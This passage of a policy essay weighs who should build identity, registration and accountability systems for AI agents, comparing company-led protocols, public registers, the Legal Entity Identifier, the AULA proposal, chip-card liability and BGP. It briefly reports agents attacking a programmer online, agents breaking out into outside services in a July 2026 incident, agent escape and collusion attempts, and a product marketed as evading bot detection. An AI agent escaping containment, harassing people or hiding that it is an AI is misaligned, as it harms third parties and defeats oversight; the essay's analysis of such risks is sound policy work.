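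Work on payment and identity has gone to older bodies with different rules. At the FIDO Alliance, which is taking over the payment mandates, a board of companies from the highest membership tier, including Google, Visa, Mastercard and American Express, approves specifications. At the OpenID Foundation, members vote on final specifications, and individuals can join for a small annual fee. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers are developing signatures for agents' web requests, has no members and takes no formal votes. Anyone can join its mailing-list discussions. The chairs of each working group judge whether there is "rough consensus", and a steering group reviews the result. Meeting fees, sponsors and the non-profit Internet Society pay for the IETF's work.

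Anyone can also publish an IETF draft, which lapses after six months unless somebody renews it. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a draft published in April, proposes a federated registry that ties each agent's identity to hardware. Such a draft is one author's proposal and has no official standing until a group takes it up.

None of these bodies reserves a vote for small businesses or consumers. Shopify, which supplies software to many small shops, is probably the closest they come to having a representative on the Agentic AI Foundation's board. The bakery's owner could take part in the IETF for free, but she would have to use her evenings to debate with engineers who are paid by their employers to take part.

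### The case for leaving it to companies

Chan argues that companies will build most of what agents need because it makes their products more valuable. People are more likely to use an agent if they can limit its spending, preview its actions and undo its mistakes, so developers have a reason to offer these controls. Website owners want to block spam but admit customers' agents, so anti-bot companies have a reason to distinguish the two. Agents need compatible protocols to interact with one another, and existing standards bodies can supply them.

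He thinks only one gap clearly requires government. If the events firm's agent presents an official company ID, the bakery's software needs the government's public key to check the signature. A contractor can build everything else, but only the government can provide access to its own records. Providing that access would be cheap in countries that already have digital IDs.

Chan thinks companies may not always serve their users. A developer might set the default spending limit too high or hide the undo button for certain actions. He wants consumer protection agencies to test agents for such problems and governments to collect data on how people use them. If private systems fail, governments could bring companies together to write standards, regulate them, or set up institutions to do the work. But governments may lack the technical skill, lobbyists may weaken government systems, and people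 may avoid those systems for fear of surveillance.

He has largely been right about protocols, which companies have merged and extended together without a government order. IBM merged its own protocol for agent messages into A2A in August 2025. In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other, released a joint extension to MCP that lets a tool show forms and charts inside a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and two other products already support it, according to Nalley.

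His argument is weaker for people who are neither customers nor partners. Developers gain users by letting them undo an agent's actions, but gain little by making it easier for strangers to claim compensation. The bakery's owner can buy protection against bots, and the companies that sell it will try to please her. But Shambaugh, the programmer whom an agent attacked online, had no contract with anybody responsible for the agent, and no company stood to profit from helping him find its operator.

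### The case for a public register

Someone who wants to sue a company can find its address for legal papers in an official register, without having to track down the shareholders. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that AI agents will need something similar once they make contracts and spend money with little supervision. If lawmakers hold an agent's user or developer liable for what it does, they should also require a public link between the agent and that person or company, because the right to sue will be of little use to people who can't find the defendant.

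Hadfield places registration in a long history. States registered land so they could tax it, and gave people official surnames so they could find them. Later they registered companies, professions and cars. Registration lets courts and officials know whom they are dealing with, and the threat of losing it gives the registered party a reason to behave. She argues that private registers can manage relations among their own members, but that third parties who never joined need a public one. Shambaugh is an example of such a third party.

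Her scheme would make businesses check an agent's registration before dealing with it, much as employers must check that a job applicant may work in the country. A regulator could then cancel the registration of an agent that broke the rules, and the agent would quickly lose its economic value. Nobody would have to find the computer it ran on. This is an advantage over other ways to stop an agent, several of which fail if it runs on its operator's own machine.

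The duty to check would be hard on the bakery, though. The 300-cake order came through an ordinary web form, and the owner couldn't tell that an agent had filled it in. A law that fined her for serving an unregistered agent would punish the victim. If the law excused businesses that had no reason to suspect an agent, dishonest operators would have another reason to make their agents look like people. The duty makes more sense for banks, cloud companies and large platforms, which already check their customers and can spread the cost over millions of transactions.

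A register could also treat agents as legal persons, able to own property and be sued in their own names. Hadfield thinks the law may well develop this way, and notes that such agents would need assets or insurance to pay claims. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels of registration modelled on company law, starting with a unique identifier. He would offer limited liability to encourage people to register, but let courts set it aside in cases of abuse. Limited liability would leave the bakery worse off unless the agent had to hold enough money or insurance to cover its orders, because the bakery would otherwise know whom to sue but be unable to recover its money.

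In August 2026 Hadfield and two colleagues published a design that needs no new law. It came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) suggest that private registries issue each agent an identifier without its principal's name. The events firm's agent would work like this:

1. The firm registers the agent with a registry and proves who is responsible for it.
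2. The registry issues an identifier and stores a profile, which can include the agent's model, its authority and its principal.
3. The bakery chooses how much to check. It might ignore the identifier for a birthday cake, confirm that it exists for thirty cakes, and ask to see the agent's authority for 300.
4. If nobody collects the cakes, the bakery asks the registry to trace the agent. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive details and release them only through a legal process.

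The identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that each business sees a different one. This stops businesses from combining their records to track a customer across the web, but it also stops them from discovering that the same firm has let them both down. Only the registry can connect their complaints, so it would need a duty to look for such patterns. Hadfield and colleagues also want the registry to record when somebody copies, splits or merges agents, since one registered agent may become a thousand within hours.

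This proposal is easier to start than the statutory one and could come before it. A voluntary registry would show which information businesses ask for before a parliament made any of it compulsory. But without a law, the operators who most need tracing have no reason to join.

Governments also need to identify their own agents. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reports that US agencies may need something like a digital birth certificate for each agent. Douglas Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said on 10 August that the government had no unified system for identifying agents across agencies, and that he planned to begin testing one that autumn. Such a system would let an agency check which agents may read its files, as the events firm's directory does for its own staff. It would not help a business outside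 government, such as the bakery, so Cossa's remarks are weak support for a public register.

### A mixed system that already exists

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for companies and other organisations, used mainly in finance. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators and trading partners struggled to work out which of its many subsidiaries owed money to whom. The G20 group of large economies endorsed a global system of identifiers in 2012. A Swiss non-profit, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), has managed the system since 2014. A committee of public authorities from more than 50 countries oversees GLEIF.

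GLEIF leaves applications to roughly 40 accredited issuers, including stock exchanges, national business registers and private companies. If the events firm applied, an issuer would check its details against the official company register and publish its name, address and any parent company. The firm would typically pay between £40 and £100, then pay again each year to renew the entry. The issuer passes part of the fee to GLEIF. Anyone can search the database for free, and a firm can switch issuers and keep the same code.

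More than 2.5 million organisations have an LEI, but the UK alone has more than five million private businesses. Coverage is best where the law requires an LEI. Since January 2018, EU rules have in effect barred investment firms from carrying out many trades for a client that could have an LEI but doesn't. The number of LEIs roughly doubled in 2017 as clients prepared for the rules. A small events firm is unlikely to have one, and a consumer such as Anna, who sent an agent to buy running shoes, can't get one for her private shopping.

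An LEI identifies a company but not the agents that act for it. Since 2022, GLEIF has offered a partial solution called the verifiable LEI, a signed digital credential that a company can use to prove that a particular person represents it. The events firm could use the same method to vouch for its agent's key. The bakery's software would then follow the signatures from the agent to the firm and look up the firm's address.

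This arrangement divides the work sensibly. Public authorities oversee the rules, a non-profit maintains the system, competing businesses deal with applicants, and the registered companies pay. But it was slow to set up. GLEIF was created six years after Lehman collapsed, and identifying companies is much simpler than identifying agents, which can copy themselves overnight.

### Security, neutrality and interoperability

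Chan suggests judging privately built systems by whether they are secure, treat all agents fairly and work with one another. The same tests are useful for public and mixed systems.

On security, he expects large companies to protect their long-built reputations, and correctly points out that private companies championed encrypted web connections, though many websites adopted them only after browsers introduced warnings. MCP is a more recent test. With ordinary OAuth tokens, a developer usually registers an application with a service in advance. MCP lets agents and tools connect without this step, and Nalley acknowledges that attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access. MCP's maintainers are working on remedies, including registries of trusted tools. This fits Chan's expectation that private builders will fix problems as they appear, but users of the early versions bear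 the risk in the meantime.

A state register would be an obvious target for thieves. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The LEI system holds little worth stealing because most of its data is public, but the data can be public only because the system covers organisations. A register of people who run agents at home would need the pseudonyms and neutral storage that Hadfield and colleagues propose.

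Neutrality is harder to judge, because a protocol can be neutral even if the companies that use it are not. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that housing A2A and MCP in the same foundation could make it easier for businesses to choose among AI suppliers. But neither protocol requires a shop to admit an agent. Amazon's cloud division has a seat on the foundation's board, while Amazon's shop tries to keep out the agents of Perplexity and Meta. A foundation can prevent Google from rewriting A2A to suit its own agents, but only a competition authority or a court can order Amazon to admit other companies' agents.

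A government can require equal treatment, but it may also discriminate. It could refuse to register agents from a foreign rival or from a group it dislikes, which would shut them out of the whole market. The LEI system offers some protection because an applicant can try another issuer. With a state register, applicants could get similar protection by appealing to a court, at least where courts are independent.

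Private companies have made the most progress on interoperability, though mainly in how agents exchange messages. Identity is more fragmented. Visa requires companies that let users pay through agents to register with it, and American Express protects only purchases made by agents registered with it. A developer who wants to use both must register twice, and neither registration helps a bakery whose customers pay cash when they collect their orders. Hadfield expects private registers to fragment in this way. Public registers are fragmented too, because countries and American states each register companies separately. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) exists partly to solve that problem, so it is a better model for an international agent ID than any national register.

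Chan's division of labour seems right for protocols but too narrow for identity. Companies can write and maintain the formats. But a public authority should at least decide when a registry must reveal the person behind an agent, because the registry's paying customers will usually prefer to keep that person hidden.

### Risks that no customer pays to prevent

Chan thinks companies have only weak reasons to set up federated monitoring, just as they do for circuit breakers. Under federated monitoring, they would pool anonymous data about their agents to spot trouble that none of them could see alone, but a company that shares its data may reveal a weakness to its rivals. In finance, the United States did not create a council to watch for such trouble until after the 2008 crisis.

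In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the agents left traces at OpenAI, Hugging Face and four other services. A body that received reports from all six might have connected the events sooner, but only if it had someone on duty at the weekend and OpenAI had recognised that its own warnings were worth reporting.

Chan's essay mentions neither this break-in nor OpenAI's decision in September to pause work on its most capable models. He concluded that governments should watch for systemic risks but that significant intervention was not yet justified. The events of 2026 weaken the second claim. OpenAI's pause shows that a company will sometimes make a large sacrifice to contain its agents, but OpenAI acted after the agents had reached outside systems, and its decision did not bind anyone else.

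Courts may add to the pressure on companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If the state wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to monitor their agents. But lawsuits are slow and can only address harm that somebody has noticed and traced to a defendant able to pay.

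A lighter measure would give outsiders more information. Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers publish a report, perhaps every quarter, on how their models behave in use, including attempts by agents to escape or collude. Developers already hold most of the data. The proposal relies on social pressure at first, with one company setting an example for the rest. Companies would be tempted to leave out embarrassing incidents, so a regulator or auditor should be able to check the figures. Incident reporting is better suited to legal requirements than protocol design is, because officials can require a company to report a break-in without understanding how the protocol works.

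### A proposal for the whole set

Blycha and colleagues offer a more ambitious plan called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It would provide information about who is legally responsible for an agent and whether that person validly granted its authority, in a form that software can check while the agent acts. Existing protocols can establish only that an agent exists and has technical permission to do something.

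Under AULA, the events firm would enter its agent in a legal registry as an object tied to the firm. It would attach a "smart legal instrument", a document with clauses that software can evaluate. One clause might limit cake orders to £200. Another could refer to whatever consumer law applies to the order on that day. When the agent tried to order 300 cakes, the software would evaluate the clauses and could refuse the order because of the spending limit. Withdrawing the agent's authority in the registry would be what the paper calls a legal kill switch.

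The paper sorts today's tools into three layers, to which AULA adds its own parts.

| Layer or part | What it does | Who runs it or would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, such as MCP and A2A | Connects agents to tools and to one another | The Agentic AI Foundation's projects |
| Authentication and authorisation, such as OAuth and SPIFFE | Identifies software and grants it access | Standards bodies write the rules, and each organisation runs its own system |
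| Company management of agents, such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Tracks a company's agents from creation to removal | The company, using a vendor's software |
| AULA's legal registry | Ties each agent to a legal person | An independent registry, which the paper treats as a role for government |
| AULA's legal instruments | Set out the agent's authority and the law that applies | The organisations that make contracts about the agent, within the limits of legislation |
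| AULA's control plane | Manages the checks that software makes as agents act | An open question in the paper |

Blycha and colleagues also leave open how to govern the registry, although they want registration to be a condition of taking part in the economy. Whoever controlled the registry could stop a business from using agents at all. The registry would need an appeal process and protection against political misuse before registration became compulsory.

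Some law will also be hard to translate into clauses, just as a payment mandate can't test whether shoes are "really nice". The paper distinguishes clauses with a definite answer from those that require a judgement about meaning. If a language model makes that judgement, an attacker can try to mislead it as they would any other agent. Blycha and colleagues list drafting, and participants outside the framework, among AULA's limits, and they haven't yet tested the architecture with real agents and disputes. So there is little evidence so far for their warning that economies could become unstable without such an architecture.

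The registry could be useful without the rest. Britain already publishes every company's name and registered office, so the government could let companies add their agents' public keys to those entries. The bakery's software would check the order's signature against the register and find the events firm's address before the bakery bought any ingredients. The state would have to do little more than provide the access to official records that Chan recommends, and the owner would get the kind of public record that Hadfield wants. This would not cover agents run by private individuals, but orders for 300 decorated cakes usually come from businesses.

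## Why parties adopt or refuse shared systems

Even if companies could list their agents' public keys in an official register, the bakery would gain nothing until events firms listed theirs and the bakery's order form checked them. Firms and sellers each have little reason to go first, because publishing keys and paying to check them bring little benefit unless both happen. American banks and shops similarly waited for each other to adopt chip cards until the card networks changed who paid for fraud.

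### The chip-card liability shift

The magnetic stripe on a payment card gives the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code each time, which makes a copied code almost useless. This works only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that can read it. Before October 2015, the issuing bank generally bore the loss from in-person fraud, so a shop that bought a new terminal was mostly saving the bank's money.

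In 2011 and 2012 the US card networks announced a rule that would take effect on 1 October 2015. As Visa explained it, whichever party caused a chip transaction not to happen would pay for any resulting counterfeit fraud.

| | Shop can read chips | Shop can't read chips |
|---|---|---|
| Card has a chip | Bank pays | Shop pays |
| Card has no chip | Bank pays | Bank pays |

Only the top right-hand case was new, but it gave both sides a reason to act, whereas previously each could wait for the other. A bank that issued a chip card no longer paid when someone used a counterfeit copy at an old terminal. Each new chip card also put pressure on shops to upgrade, because it made keeping an old terminal riskier.

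Few shops were ready by the deadline. About 392,000 US locations accepted chip cards in September 2015, under 9% of the total implied by Visa's later figures. Visa reported that the share was 37% a year after the deadline (Visa 2016), 59% in December 2017 (Visa 2017) and 80% in June 2019 (Visa 2019). The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that nearly 90% of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments used chips in 2022, up from less than 5% in 2015.

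Counterfeit fraud fell sharply at first. By March 2019, according to Visa, it was 87% lower than in September 2015 at shops that had completed the upgrade and 62% lower across all US shops. But fraud as a whole did not fall in the first year. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, report these totals for credit and debit cards:

| Card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
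|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote, including online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

Some of the criminals probably moved online, as they had in other countries. The Atlanta Fed (2019) gives this as one reason why remote fraud on British cards reached £409 million in 2017, but also notes that people were buying more online. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, allows for that growth by comparing fraud with spending. On the debit networks of Visa, Mastercard and Discover, remote fraud rose from $14.30 per $10,000 spent in 2013 to $16.90 in 2015, before the shift could have had much effect. It then rose by less than $2 over the next two years. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less need to move because in-person fraud was still fairly easy.

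The Kansas City Fed's later figures for in-person fraud support this. On the same debit networks, counterfeit fraud fell from $9.00 per $10,000 spent in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then rose to $9.10 by 2021. Counterfeiters can copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, which makes the terminal read the stripe instead. Fraud with lost or stolen cards nearly tripled, from $1.60 to $4.50, because these networks mostly didn't ask for a PIN. By 2021 shops bore $7.90 of in-person fraud per $10,000 and banks bore $4.30.

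For these cards, the rule shifted losses more than it reduced them. It gave banks and shops a reason to adopt chips, and they did, but it did not reward them for requiring a PIN or removing the magnetic stripe. A rule that rewards agents for signing their requests could fail in the same way if agents can order through the ordinary web form without a signature.

### When signing is worth the cost

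Suppose that signing its agent's requests costs an operator £3 a month. If every website rewarded signed requests, for instance by waiving deposits, the operator would gain £10 a month. If only a share of websites do so, call it *s*, the operator gains *s* × £10. It therefore signs when:

*s* × £10 > £3, or *s* > 30%

Signing costs the operator £3. It would gain £2 if 20% of websites rewarded signing and £4 if 40% did, so it signs only in the second case.

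Whether a website gains from checking signatures likewise depends on how many agents sign. Suppose that checking costs a website £4 a month and would save it £10 if every agent signed. The website starts checking only when more than 40% of agents' requests carry a signature. If nobody signs and nobody checks, neither side gains by going first. Yet if all operators signed and all websites checked, each operator would be £7 a month better off and each website £6. This is a network effect, in which the value of a system to one user depends on how many others use it.

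In practice, some operators gain more from signing than others, so adoption by a few can lead to adoption by more. An operator that would gain £30 a month if every website offered rewards will sign once 10% of websites do, and its signed traffic may persuade more websites to check signatures.

Verifying an agent's signature takes little computing time. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a system in which websites verify signed requests and apply their own terms and prices, and its test version added less than a millisecond to each request. An operator may lose much more from having its agent recognised. Suppose signing costs an operator £3 a month and would earn it £10 a month if every website rewarded it. The operator then breaks even if 30% of websites do so. Now suppose that 20% of websites shut out any agent that identifies itself, as Amazon has tried to do, and that exclusion from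 every website would cost the operator £10 a month. Signing then costs another £2 a month, so the operator needs 50% of websites to reward it.

Outside pressure can change these sums in several ways. The amounts below are invented to illustrate how each measure works, so they don't show which is strongest.

| Measure | Example | Share of websites that must reward signing |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% |
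| Gatekeeper's rule | A company that filters traffic for 20% of websites rewards signing on all of them | 30%, but only 10 percentage points remain to be found |
| Legal duty | An unsigned agent's operator has a 5% chance each month of a £20 fine, an average of £1 | 20% |
| Subsidy | Someone pays £2 of the monthly cost | 10% |
| Liability shift | The operator of an unsigned agent pays for disputed orders, an average of £2.50 a month | 5% |

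A gatekeeper can get a shared system adopted fastest if it is large enough. The big mailbox providers could make bulk senders authenticate their email because hardly any bulk sender can do without them. For agents, the nearest equivalent is Cloudflare, which according to Chowdhury handles traffic for more than 20% of the web. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a separate class for agents that sign their requests and follow its policy, so its customers can treat them differently from other bots. But Cloudflare also announced that, from 15 September 2026, websites new to its service would by default block agents on pages with advertising. If a website blocks signed agents along with unsigned ones, it gives operators no reason to have their agents sign requests.

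A legal duty to sign agents is hard to enforce because unsigned agents are hard to trace. It would work better on platforms that host thousands of agents than on individuals, much as the US caller ID mandate applies to phone companies rather than callers. A subsidy is easier to arrange, and free certificates helped secure the web. But operators gain nothing from signing, even for free, if no website checks the signatures.

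A liability shift could end the standoff by giving both sides a reason to adopt signatures, as it did with chip cards. The operator would pay for a disputed order if its agent hadn't signed, and the website would pay if the agent had signed but the website hadn't checked. Each newly signed agent would then make it more expensive for a website to ignore signatures. But somebody has to collect the money. Card networks can do so because they have rules for the banks on both sides and handle the payment. No such network connects the bakery with the events firm, whose client was going to pay on collection. American Express's promise to cover some mistakes by registered agents gives developers a similar reason to register, but only for purchases on its cards.

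Even a working liability shift may not be enough to get a shared system adopted. American shops are generally liable for online card fraud, but the bank bears the loss if the shop uses 3D Secure, which asks the customer for extra proof of identity such as a one-time password. Hayashi reports that shops in the United States have adopted it less widely than those in Britain or the European Union. An extra step at the checkout can lose sales, which may cost a shop more than the fraud that 3D Secure prevents.

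### Why partial adoption tells websites little

Websites would have a simpler reason to check signatures if a missing one suggested that a request was malicious. Whether it does depends heavily on how many honest agents sign. Suppose a website receives 10,000 requests from agents, 100 of them malicious, and none of the malicious ones is signed.

| Honest requests with a signature | Honest requests without one | Malicious requests without one | Chance that an unsigned request is malicious |
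|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,910 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 990 | 100 | 9.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 50.3% |

Overall, 1% of requests are malicious, so when only 10% of honest agents sign, a missing signature is almost no evidence of malice. A website that refused every unsigned request would turn away 89 honest ones for each malicious one. If 99% of honest agents signed, it would turn away about one honest request for each malicious one. Most of the improvement in how well a missing signature identifies malicious requests comes from the last tenth of honest agents to sign, which probably belong to the hobbyists and small firms with the least reason to do so.

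The table is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the website knows which requests come from agents. If the website also received 10,000 requests from people, who don't sign theirs, and couldn't tell them apart from agents' requests, the chance that an unsigned request was malicious would be about 1% even after 99% of honest agents had signed. Malicious operators may also sign. If half of them did, the 50.3% in the table would fall to 34%.

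Websites therefore do better at first to reward signed requests than to punish unsigned ones. A signature is useful from the start because the website can link complaints to the same platform, whether or not other agents sign. Chowdhury's design, for example, can't force an agent to sign its requests, but the agent must sign to use its owner's subscription, buy paid content or obtain a receipt.

### How many agents identify themselves

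*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. It relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test what the agents sent to websites.

| Practice | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Supports Model Context Protocol (MCP) | 20 |
| Publishes a stable User-Agent name and IP addresses for websites to check | 7 |
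| Uses a Chrome-like User-Agent name and a home or local IP address | 6 |
| Supports Agent2Agent | 6 |
| Signs its web requests | 1 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent is the one that signs. For 21 of the products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. Some developers sell avoiding recognition as part of their product. Browser Use, which makes one of the agents, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

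Twenty products support MCP and one signs its requests, as we would expect from the model. A product that adopts MCP can immediately use the many tools that already support it, whereas signing requests mostly helps websites, and only those that check the signatures.

Adoption has advanced somewhat beyond that list. Cloudflare reports that Amazon's AgentCore Browser, a service for companies that build their own agents, has adopted signing. It started with one key for the whole service, so a signature showed that a request came from Amazon's platform but not which customer's agent had sent it. Amazon planned to give each customer a separate key once the protocol matured. The protocol is unfinished. In September 2026 the responsible group at the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) as a working draft. Meunier and Major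 work for Cloudflare and Google, so the draft has influential supporters, but developers don't have to use it.

These are all counts of products, and the share of requests that are signed could be quite different. ChatGPT's agent signs its requests, so if it made half of all agents' visits to a website, it alone would bring the signed share to half. Even then, the website would be in the second row of the earlier table, where only 2% of unsigned requests are malicious.

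Websites can also try to recognise agents without their operators' cooperation. *Whose Agent Are You? (2026)* offers a framework for fingerprinting web agents, which means identifying them by the technical traces they leave. If such methods work well, operators lose less by signing, because their agents would be recognised anyway. Hiding becomes more advantageous if agents learn to imitate people more closely.

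### Who benefits when one party adopts

Some systems avoid the standoff altogether because they are useful to the first company that adopts them.

| System | What a lone adopter gains | Who else has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback of a company's own files | It can repair its agents' mistakes | Nobody |
| Company identity system | It can limit, trace and disable its own agents | Nobody |
| Signed web requests | Very little | Websites that check signatures |
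| Dispute body | Very little | Operators who accept its decisions, and someone to carry them out |
| Shutdown contact for strangers | Almost nothing, but strangers can have its agent stopped | Nobody |

Chan and colleagues suggest that organisations with few resources might concentrate on infrastructure that doesn't require wide adoption, though they take no firm position on priorities. This is sensible advice for each organisation, but if they all followed it, the events firm would be able to restore its own files and disable its own agents before the bakery had anyone to call.

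The shutdown contact presents a different problem from signing. Suppose that keeping someone available to answer strangers' complaints costs the events firm £3 a month and saves businesses like the bakery £30. The bakery could benefit even if no other firm had a contact, so the events firm doesn't need others to adopt first. But the firm itself gains nothing, however many others adopt. In the model, its £10 benefit becomes zero, which is always less than the £3 cost.

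Encouraging a few large companies to go first might be enough to start signing, but it would therefore do little here. The firm needs a duty to provide the contact, a payment that covers the full cost, or liability for the strangers' losses. If it had to pay the £30 itself, it would spend £3 to avoid that loss. A platform could also require a contact from every operator it hosts, but most of the benefit would go to people who aren't its customers.

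### Lock-in and the Border Gateway Protocol

Once most parties have adopted a system, whatever its designers left out is hard to add. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) is an example. The internet's tens of thousands of separately run networks use it to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass these announcements on to their own neighbours. The engineers who designed BGP in 1989 included no way to check that a network had any right to the addresses it announced.

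On 24 February 2008, after Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube, Pakistan Telecom announced a false route to 256 of YouTube's addresses. It meant to divert only traffic inside Pakistan, but its international carrier, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. YouTube had announced the same addresses as part of a block of 1,024, and routers choose the more specific route, so much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and was discarded. YouTube responded by announcing smaller blocks of its own, and PCCW stopped passing on the false route after about two hours.

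A remedy now exists that resembles the signing of agents' requests. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce those addresses, and other networks discard any announcement that contradicts the record. If YouTube had published a record in 2008 and PCCW had checked it, the false route would have stopped at PCCW.

The organisations that allocate internet addresses have offered these records since about 2011, but the records didn't cover more than half of the routes for IPv4, the older and still widely used kind of internet address, until May 2024. AT&T began to discard routes that contradict the records in 2019, and most of the largest carriers have followed, but many smaller networks still don't check. Networks also have to accept routes that have no record, because refusing them would cut off a large part of the internet. Websites have the same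 problem with unsigned requests.

Another gap in the check is that it confirms which network a route claims to end at but not the networks along the way, so an attacker can falsely claim to be next to the rightful network. BGPsec, a standard published in 2017, closes this gap by having every network on the route add its signature, but hardly anyone uses it. A carrier that checks only the end of each route protects its customers from many accidents even if its neighbours do nothing, whereas a single network that doesn't take part breaks BGPsec's chain of signatures.

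This is an argument for settling early how to identify an agent's operator. If thousands of shops build order forms and MCP tools that accept anonymous agents, requiring identification later would break the agents that depend on them, and any shop that enforced the requirement first would lose orders. But an early standard can also lock in the wrong design. Chowdhury notes that in July 2025 Cloudflare began testing payment for each page a crawler fetched, then announced a year later that it was moving towards payment for content that appears in an answer. A standard built around the first method might have been out of date within a year.

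A reasonable compromise is to reserve a place for the operator's identity in every order from the start but leave its exact contents open to change. Both sides should also agree on a version at the beginning of each exchange, as MCP already requires. Browsers and websites agree on a version of the encryption protocol when they set up a secure connection, so the main browser makers could drop two outdated versions in 2020, once most websites supported a newer one.

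Companies may also create lock-in on purpose. Chan warns that an identification or certification system might work only for agents from one platform, just as a business can't transfer its Google Maps profile to Yelp. He had seen no evidence of this among agents when he wrote. If the events firm left its platform after three years of orders that its clients collected and paid for, it might have a good record there and none anywhere else, so every bakery would again ask it for a deposit. The firm would avoid this if it could take its identifier and record to another platform, as companies can keep their Legal Entity Identifier when they change issuers.
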